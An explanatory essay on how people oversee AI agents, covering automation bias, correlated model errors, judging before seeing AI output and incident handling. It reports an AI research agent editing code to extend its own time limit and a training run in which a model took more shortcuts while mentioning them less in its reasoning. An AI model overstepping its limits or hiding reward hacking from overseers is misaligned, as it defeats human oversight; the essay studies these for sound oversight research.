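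The Ethiopian crew, by contrast, had supposedly heard of MCAS and refreshed their training in the procedure. Flight data suggest that they used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The data also suggest that the switches were back in their normal position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

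So knowing about MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. But it would have given the Lion Air crew a reason to connect the stabiliser with the flaps, and to look for the runaway stabiliser procedure rather than other plausible ones.

KNKT reports that Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Boeing also began updating manuals and training, but the redesign left pilots with much less to work out for themselves.

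### Noticing errors in an agent's work

AI agents meet all the conditions for automation surprise. They choose their own steps, their users often have a poor idea of how they work, and their feedback is hard to use. Passi and Singh point out that developers can easily display a scrolling log of an agent's tool use, but this does little to help users notice that the agent has kept false information. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

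The laboratory in the study, where one fly had stood in for the whole group, gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks. The team repeats these tasks with different agents, versions and prompts, then examines the results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously.

In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "swing" (leg in the air) or "stance" (leg on the ground). The agent had to calculate the leg's speed from its position in each video frame, smooth out the noise, and apply a cutoff. It also had to use a second file to exclude times when the fly was grooming or standing still.

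The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs' movement. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. This check takes only a glance, but someone who didn't know how flies walk wouldn't think to do it.

The plot would not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message, and the plot still looks plausible.

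An overseer who checks only the final result can miss such a shift. Suppose a leg swings for four frames in every ten. If each label moves one frame later, the first swing frame is labelled "stance" and the first stance frame is labelled "swing". Two labels in ten are now wrong, but the agent still correctly reports that the leg swings 40 per cent of the time. Comparing a few labels with the video might expose the error, if the overseer thought to do it.

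Agents can also try to get around their limits. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran out of time, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have made the experiments faster. An overseer who knows that agents can do this will check whether the agent kept to its limits as well as whether it finished.

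Experts can be wrong about an agent's habits too. In a small experiment, a detailed prompt produced more output than a sparse one, and the sparse prompt gave slightly worse results. The lead researcher had expected the sparse prompt to produce more output by making the agent explore more. Overseers have to learn these habits from repeated tests, and what they learn can go out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

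### What to know about an agent in advance

The aviation cases and laboratory findings suggest what overseers should know about an agent before they start work. Passi and Singh did not measure whether people with this knowledge catch more errors, so the argument that overseers should have it rests mostly on analogy.

Overseers should know from memory what the agent can access and what depends on those things. The engineer on call, for example, should know that refunds depend on the payment table. The company can give overseers less to remember by limiting what the agent can do. Passi and Singh describe settings that restrict which files and outside services an agent can use, or that require approval for serious actions. If the agent can't alter the database, the engineer has one less danger to keep in mind.

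Overseers also need a fairly detailed sense of normal behaviour, so that they notice when something is missing. If refunds stop at three in the morning, the only sign may be fewer lines in a log. An engineer who knows roughly how many refunds to expect at that hour might notice. An alarm for missing refunds would be better still, and Sarter and Woods drew a similar lesson when pilots in their study overlooked the vanished symbols.

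An agent's typical errors are easier to keep in writing than in memory. The overseer reads a short list of them at the start of a shift, and the list can be updated after every test. The overseer doesn't have to recite the list, but should recognise a listed error when it appears in the agent's work.

Finally, overseers should know which signals could contradict the agent's report, and where they come from. If the agent says that payments are working again, the bank's record of money received could show otherwise. People under pressure can easily choose a bad source. When the Lion Air pilots could not tell which altitude reading to believe, the first officer asked air traffic control. But the controller's radar gets its altitude data from the aircraft, so, as KNKT notes, the answer could add nothing new. An engineer who asks the company's chat assistant whether the agent's fix has worked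 may be making the same mistake.

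## What changes when the AI being checked is also the source of facts?

When the engineer on call asks the chat assistant whether the coding agent's database change is safe, the answer comes from the same AI model that planned the change. How much the engineer can rely on that answer depends on how often the two systems are wrong about the same things.

### How shared errors get past a check

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. An overseer compares each answer with a reference and investigates only when the two differ. The reference could be a database that other people compiled or a chatbot that uses the agent's own model. Each is also wrong on 100 questions, but the database repeats 20 of the agent's errors and the chatbot repeats 80.

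| | Database | Chatbot on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that the reference exposes | 80 | 20 |
| Agent's errors that get through | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms, where only the reference is wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Answers on which agent and reference agree | 840 | 960 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Errors would get through in 10 per cent of all cases without any check, compared with 2 per cent with the database and 8 per cent with the chatbot, so comparing every answer with the chatbot catches few errors.

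The database and the chatbot are equally accurate, so testing each one alone would not show which is the better check. In daily use, a busy overseer could easily conclude that the chatbot is more dependable, because it contradicts the agent only 40 times, while the database does so 160 times. Half of the contradictions are false alarms in both cases.

To find out how many errors two systems share, an organisation has to compare both with answers it has other reasons to trust. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of such answers to look for shared mistakes. Answers that an AI helped write are less suitable because they may contain the same errors. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested AI systems that score job interviews. AI had helped produce the reference decisions, so Alsayed reports how often the systems disagreed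 with them and does not call the disagreements errors.

### People who check claims with a tool

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied people checking facts with an AI that is sometimes wrong. The AI was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time and now several generations old. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from ChatGPT, or both, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

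People with no help judged 59 per cent of the claims correctly. The paragraphs raised this to 73 per cent and ChatGPT's explanation raised it to 74 per cent. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. The AI looked like the better tool on average, but the results look very different when Si and colleagues separate the claims that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong.

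| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had nothing to read. Showing them the paragraphs as well did not reliably fix this, possibly because ChatGPT had written its explanations from the same paragraphs, so the two sources were not fully independent. When the paragraphs lacked part of the evidence, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent, and people's accuracy fell too. With only 16 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

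More recent experiments have found similar results, with some complications. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three paragraphs selected by a keyword search, and some had an explanation from the model that had extracted the details. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more of the details and caught fewer errors.

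The design made the model look worse than it might be in practice. Irons and colleagues told it to invent plausible wrong answers, because its own answers were all correct. They then told it to justify whatever answer it was given, though it sometimes objected anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fluent justification makes errors harder to catch, but it can't show how often a model would defend mistakes it hadn't been told to make.

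Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose science and mathematics questions that their participants, high-school graduates, could not solve. The questions came from an Indian entrance examination, and each was shown with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 per cent of the right answers and about 53 per cent of the wrong ones (calculated from the reported accuracy). An explanation in favour of the answer raised these figures to 75 and 58 per cent. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68 per cent of the right answers and 47 per cent of the wrong ones.

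In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the one-sided explanation mostly increased acceptance of right answers. The five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance, since each group had only 25 people. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The two-sided explanation looks more useful, and it also helped in the 2023 experiment when ChatGPT was wrong. An overseer can easily ask an assistant for the case against its own answer, although both cases come from the same model.

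A web search draws on sources other than the AI, but it can also mislead people. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching for a false news story raised belief in it by about 20 per cent. If 30 in 100 people believed a story without searching, about 36 in 100 would believe it after a search. Scimex's science news summary, *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, reports 3,006 participants and consistent results when the researchers repeated the experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results.

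Someone who searches for the words of a false headline will probably find other sites that carry the same story. An engineer who searches for the agent's diagnosis can be misled in a similar way, because the results will be about that diagnosis and many will make it sound likely. A search for the original error message can at least return results that point to a different cause.

Giving people links to good evidence is also not enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links reduced over-reliance on AI in some studies, but that few people in those studies actively inspected the linked material.

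### Would a second model help?

Checking one model's answer with a model from another company, a common proposal, helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

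Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, and the models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so a second model would repeat roughly 60 per cent of the first one's errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, about 60 of the agent's 100 errors would get through, which is closer to the chatbot's result than to the database's.

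When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. In open-ended work they could be wrong in different ways, which would alert the overseer, but that may not happen often. In the multiple-choice test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

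Checking with a weaker model makes the errors more independent, but the weaker model is also wrong more often. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open models shared few errors with the leading ones but were right only about two thirds of the time. By a rough calculation, such a model would still miss more than two fifths of a leading model's errors and would object to about a third of the right answers, a rate of false alarms that few overseers would tolerate.

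Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a different kind of automated judge made mistakes in largely the same cases as language models.

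Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and the test included many sentences on which people disagreed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that, in one case, models had agreed on a supposedly wrong answer because the test was flawed. These problems probably make the correlations look somewhat worse than they are, but they would not easily explain all the results.

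A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first. On the Colombian test, the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent. But at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a lawyer who could recognise the right answer among them would outscore every model. An overseer should therefore investigate disagreements between models and treat agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is right.

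### The agent's account of its own work

Overseers also rely on what an agent writes about its own work, such as a closing summary or the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer. This text can become less informative while the agent's behaviour gets worse.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run accidentally penalised the model when its written reasoning showed shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per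 cent.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly, although unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Other models may behave differently, and nearly two thirds of this model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning at the end. Reading an agent's reasoning is an easy way to find problems, but if no shortcut appears there, that is only weak evidence that the agent took none.

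The text an overseer reads may also be one step further from the AI's work. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text.

### Independent sources other than memory

An overseer who can't rely on the AI has options besides memory. The engineer on call could read the database's own log, follow a printed procedure, take a measurement or phone a colleague. Each of these can be an independent check but can also lose its independence.

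A log is independent of the agent if another program writes it and the agent can't edit it. The database records which programs read the payment table, even if the agent is wrong about them. If the engineer asks the agent to summarise the log, the check depends on the agent again.

A printed procedure is independent of the AI if people wrote and tested it, and it stays readable during an outage. But if a company uses AI to draft its runbooks, the runbook and the agent's plan may contain the same mistake. Printing the author's name and the date of the last test on the page would help the overseer judge whether the procedure is independent.

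Measurement is usually the strongest check, because the result depends on the system itself. The engineer could make a small payment and see whether the money arrives. But a measurement settles only a narrow question, so a successful payment would not show that refunds work. The engineer would also need a copy of the live database to test an irreversible change safely.

A colleague is likely to give a better second opinion than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, including GPT-4o, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Two engineers who trained in the same team probably share more mistakes than two strangers in a forecasting crowd, but the gap between the models and the human forecasters is large. A colleague's opinion adds less if they have asked the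 same assistant or already heard the agent's diagnosis, which can anchor their judgement.

Memory can lose its independence from the AI too. An engineer who learnt the payment system by asking the assistant about it will have memorised the assistant's mistakes as well. Memory is also unreliable. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 46 per cent of the wrong judgements people made when they rejected a correct explanation came from personal knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because of something half-remembered from a tour. An overseer whose memory conflicts with an answer therefore has good reason to check it, but often not enough reason to overrule it.

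### What still has to be in the head

These sources help only an overseer who knows what to look for. "Which programs have read this table in the past month?" is a much better question than "Is the change safe?" because the database log contains the answer. No log or measurement shows whether the change is safe. To think of the better question, the engineer has to know that other programs may depend on the table. An engineer with time to search doesn't have to remember which ones, but one with only two minutes must already know about refunds or pause the agent first.

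The overseer also has to choose a source that doesn't depend on the agent. A company can make this easier by posting a short list of records that the agent can't change. The overseer then needs to remember only that the list exists and why it matters.

Finally, the overseer has to recognize when an answer is implausible, which sometimes takes no special knowledge. Among the people who recognized that a ChatGPT explanation was wrong without any other material, 41 per cent noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

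A consistent error is harder to spot, but a sense of what is normal helps again. If an agent reports that it recovered 12,000 failed payments overnight, the report may look excellent. An engineer who knows that the shop takes about 3,000 payments a night will see that something is wrong. A rough number is enough for this, and it is easier to remember and goes out of date more slowly than an exact one. People who lacked such knowledge often told Si and colleagues that they had simply trusted ChatGPT.

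What people already know may also affect which kind of help they can use. Palod and colleagues found that the model's reasoning helped most when participants were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against helped most when they doubted they could solve it. The participants rated their own familiarity, and the groups were small, so this is weak evidence. If this holds, an overseer who knows the payment system can benefit from reading the agent's reasoning, while a newcomer would do better to ask what could be wrong with the plan.

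## Does judging before seeing the AI's answer keep a reviewer independent?

The engineer on call saw the agent's diagnosis before forming their own, and most people who review AI output are in the same position. A common remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The evidence suggests that this makes them somewhat more independent, but that they then resist good advice as well as bad.

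### How an answer seen first shapes a review

Seeing the AI's answer first anchors the reviewer's own judgement, as the AI's mark did for the teacher grading an essay. It also affects where the reviewer looks for evidence. A radiologist who reads "enlarged heart" will look at the heart first and may give the lungs less time. Agreeing is also usually less work than objecting, because a reviewer who objects may have to say what the right answer is.

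Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of requiring reviewers to supply corrections on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and the worker marked it right or wrong. Some workers also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse than that of the others (68 against 66 per cent). The extra typing seems to have discouraged both justified and mistaken rejections.

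### Does expertise protect reviewers?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on expertise. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each image appeared next to a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

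| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that looked only at results produced with a reliable AI could not tell its strongest readers from its weakest.

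The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice and don't apply directly to hospitals. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice. The experiment's age matters less than it would in a test of a real AI, because although better models give wrong advice less often, that alone doesn't make people better at spotting it.

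*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a newer study of brain scans, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent with the AI. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60 to 47 per cent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each group gave only 30 such ratings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but the AI's effect was smaller in more experienced groups, as in the mammography experiment.

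*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar gap between doctors in training. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. Some of that gap may have little to do with the AI, because even with correct advice, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44 per cent of the malignant cases.

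These studies concern expertise in the subject matter. Employers can teach expertise in AI much faster. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

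The physicians with error-free advice scored 85 per cent and those with flawed advice 73 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a large effect remained. That is a bad sign for companies that plan to meet the AI Act's requirement for awareness of automation bias with a short course.

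A reviewer's attitude to AI may also matter. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI and automation, then a week later invited them to check the emissions tables, which looked like an unrelated task. The clearest pattern in the study was that, among the 1,230 people who did both, sceptics let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so an employer who hires reviewers without asking about their attitudes to AI may well get people who trust it too much.

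The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, yet both groups did equally well on the remaining seven. This casts doubt on the idea that planting a few errors at the start of a shift would make reviewers more careful. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers did not help either. Better-designed incentives may work, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a scheme built to discourage over-reliance reduced it among 180 participants.

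The type of error mattered far more than the bonus. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly. Scepticism makes people look harder, but they also need to understand what they are looking at, and having the definitions on screen was not enough for that.

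### Does judging first protect them?

The most detailed test of judging first also predates the current generation of AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An image-recognition system estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

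| | AI shown at once | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

\* For findings on which radiologists usually agree.

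Veterinary radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The difference almost disappeared for critical findings, possibly because everyone examined the image carefully for signs that an animal might die. Judging first may therefore make the least difference when reviewers already examine the case carefully themselves.

The effect is clearer when we compare findings just above the AI's 60 per cent threshold for flagging with those just below it, since the AI's confidence in the two was nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 48 per cent of the findings above the threshold and 20 per cent of those below it. Those who judged first reported 40 and 25 per cent. Their smaller gap probably reflects real differences in the images, because they hardly ever changed an answer after seeing a flag.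 The first group's gap was 13 percentage points larger, which is a fair estimate of the flag's effect.

All of this evidence comes from 19 people, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists also had only one image per animal and no medical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on them.

A trial with doctors and a language model had a different result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw the AI's analysis, which usually listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 75 per cent on their own, 82 per cent after revising their answers, and 85 per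 cent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent.

The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, since the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did better by about nine points, a statistically significant difference. Anchoring could produce this result, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI was usually right, so doctors who leaned on it gained. The trial is good evidence about the benefit of sound advice, but it can't show which order would protect doctors from bad advice.

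Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who judged first changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so recording a judgement first did not stop the AI from making some answers worse. The list of disagreements may have made revision easier, or doctors may be more easily persuaded by a system that gives reasons.

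The same thing happened with beginners. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had improved their accuracy.

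Judging first can also compromise the AI's independence. When physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, the list the AI was meant to produce independently contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The model did not always follow its instructions to ignore the physician's answers. A reviewer who wants two independent opinions should therefore write their own down where the AI cannot read it.

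### What judging first costs

The extra time needed to judge first is modest for work that isn't urgent. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. The doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raises the second figure to 723 seconds and makes the difference statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is a small delay for a diagnosis, but it is most of the time available to an engineer who has two minutes to stop a change.

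Reviewers may also dislike judging first, which is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps designed to slow people down so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a company requires such a step, tired reviewers may enter anything as their first judgment just to move on.

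Judging first may also discourage reviewers from consulting colleagues. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its results from the start wanted a second opinion in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for those who had judged first. The estimates are imprecise, but people who have already committed to a judgement may treat a disagreement as settled when they ought to ask someone else.

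The largest drawback of judging first is that reviewers may stick stubbornly to their first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out how to measure this. It classes switching from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong first answer when the AI is right as "incorrect self-reliance". Cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start can't be used to measure reliance, because nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. An organisation can count these errors only if it records first judgements, so it has a reason to collect them on a sample of work even if reviewers don't give one every time.

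In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists revised only 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. Based on the accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained, so the radiologists who kept their own diagnosis were usually wrong.

Confidence makes people more likely to stick with their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of switching would have a 37 per cent chance if they were one point more confident, and a 25 per cent chance if they were two points more confident. The effect remained after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The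 analysis was exploratory and covered 27 people, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

Stubbornness may be a more common problem than deferring too much to AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it, although this depended heavily on the context.

The value of judging first therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors matter. In the veterinary study, judging first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If those figures were exact, judging first would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and few organisations would keep such an AI. But if accepting an AI's error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, judging first reduces overall harm once the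 AI is wrong about one time in 20. Judging first makes sense for irreversible or dangerous decisions, and probably not for routine ones.

### Writing the criteria first

A radiologist can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, but someone reviewing a long report or a critique often has no single answer to commit to. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial that suggests how an AI critique can affect such reviewers. The trial used a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected, which its four original reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people read a detailed critique of the paper by ChatGPT, which included no rating, and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

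The average score hardly moved, from 5.75 to 5.25, but most of the disagreement vanished. That is a loss, because the person in charge can see from a 3 next to an 8 that the paper needs a closer look. Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation, but there are others, since this was a single paper with different reviewers. Only two of the four opened the paper itself, and people who read the same summary will tend to agree even if none is biased.

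Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes keeping the human judgement separate. People decide what a good answer must contain, and a language model only checks which answers contain it. The prototype is for experts who compare question-answering AI systems. The expert reads sample answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights what matters or writes a note. In Dietz's example, about the avocado trade in Mexico, the note is that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. The model rewords the note as a question, and the expert can edit the wording and marks the point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The model then looks for that point in every answer and shows the passages it found, so the expert can see whether the wording is too broad or too narrow.

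The model may not suggest criteria. This rule is meant to keep hurried reviewers from approving whatever it proposes. The previews address people's tendency to change their standards as they work through many answers. An expert who sees early how a criterion works in practice can settle it before grading everything.

Dietz does not report whether people who use the tool catch more errors. The experts read AI answers before they write their criteria, so they may overlook a point that all the answers omit. They could avoid most of this risk by noting a few criteria before opening any answer.

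Someone reviewing an agent's plan for changing a database could also list what the plan should cover before reading it. The list would include how to undo the change, which other programs use the table, and how to check that the change worked. Without such a list, the reviewer might easily approve a fluent plan that leaves out how to undo the change.

### What a reviewer must be able to produce unaided

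Reviewers can look up the details of their criteria, but they need to be able to list the main criteria from memory, because the AI's output won't remind them of a requirement it ignored. They also need to know the criteria well enough to apply them. The workers who checked emissions figures had the definitions on the screen and still missed most of the errors that depended on those definitions.

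A reviewer also needs a rough expected answer, such as the engineer's idea of how many payments the shop takes in a night. Experienced radiologists probably resist wrong suggestions better because they can form such an expectation from the image.

A reviewer who can't form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is in a weak position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People working alone got 28 per cent right. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, before answering, they got 38 per cent right, about the same as the model alone. They improved by 17 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 where it was wrong. Seeing the answers first did not mislead these people much, since they got few questions right on their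 own, but they were hardly a check on the model. A reviewer who has no idea what to expect should say so and pass the work to someone who does.

Finally, a reviewer needs to know how common the problem usually is. In the veterinary study, 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (7 per cent) were present, while the AI flagged about 145 (11 per cent). Even if it had caught every real finding, more than a third of its flags would have been false. A radiologist who knew both rates could work this out before opening an image. Nearly half of the flags were actually false, because the AI also missed some real findings.

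If an AI has already sorted the cases, reviewers need to know the rate for their own pile, and the organisation has to measure it for them. For example, if a hospital uses AI to sort mammograms by risk before a radiologist sees them, cancer is much more common in the high-risk pile than among all the women screened. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, this may change how readily radiologists call an image suspicious, without their noticing.

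## What must people know from memory when an AI system fails in live use?

An engineer with two minutes to stop a database change usually can't write down a judgement before reading the AI's answer, the way a reviewer can. Software companies have an established procedure for urgent faults in live services, and most of it still applies when an AI agent causes the fault. But the procedure works only if responders notice the fault, can reach their tools and know who is allowed to stop what. In several recent incidents, at least one of these conditions wasn't met.

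### How software teams handle an incident

Detection usually starts with an automatic alert. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (having software engineers run live services), reserves alerts for problems that need a person immediately. Less urgent problems become tickets, and everything else goes into logs that people read only when they have a reason to. The chapter allows at most two incidents per 8-to-12-hour shift, so that engineers have time to repair each fault and learn from it.

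When an AI system fails, someone has to take charge. The monitoring company Datadog keeps a separate rota of senior engineers for severe incidents, according to its *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023). The engineer on duty becomes the incident commander, while others handle repairs and deal with executives and customers.

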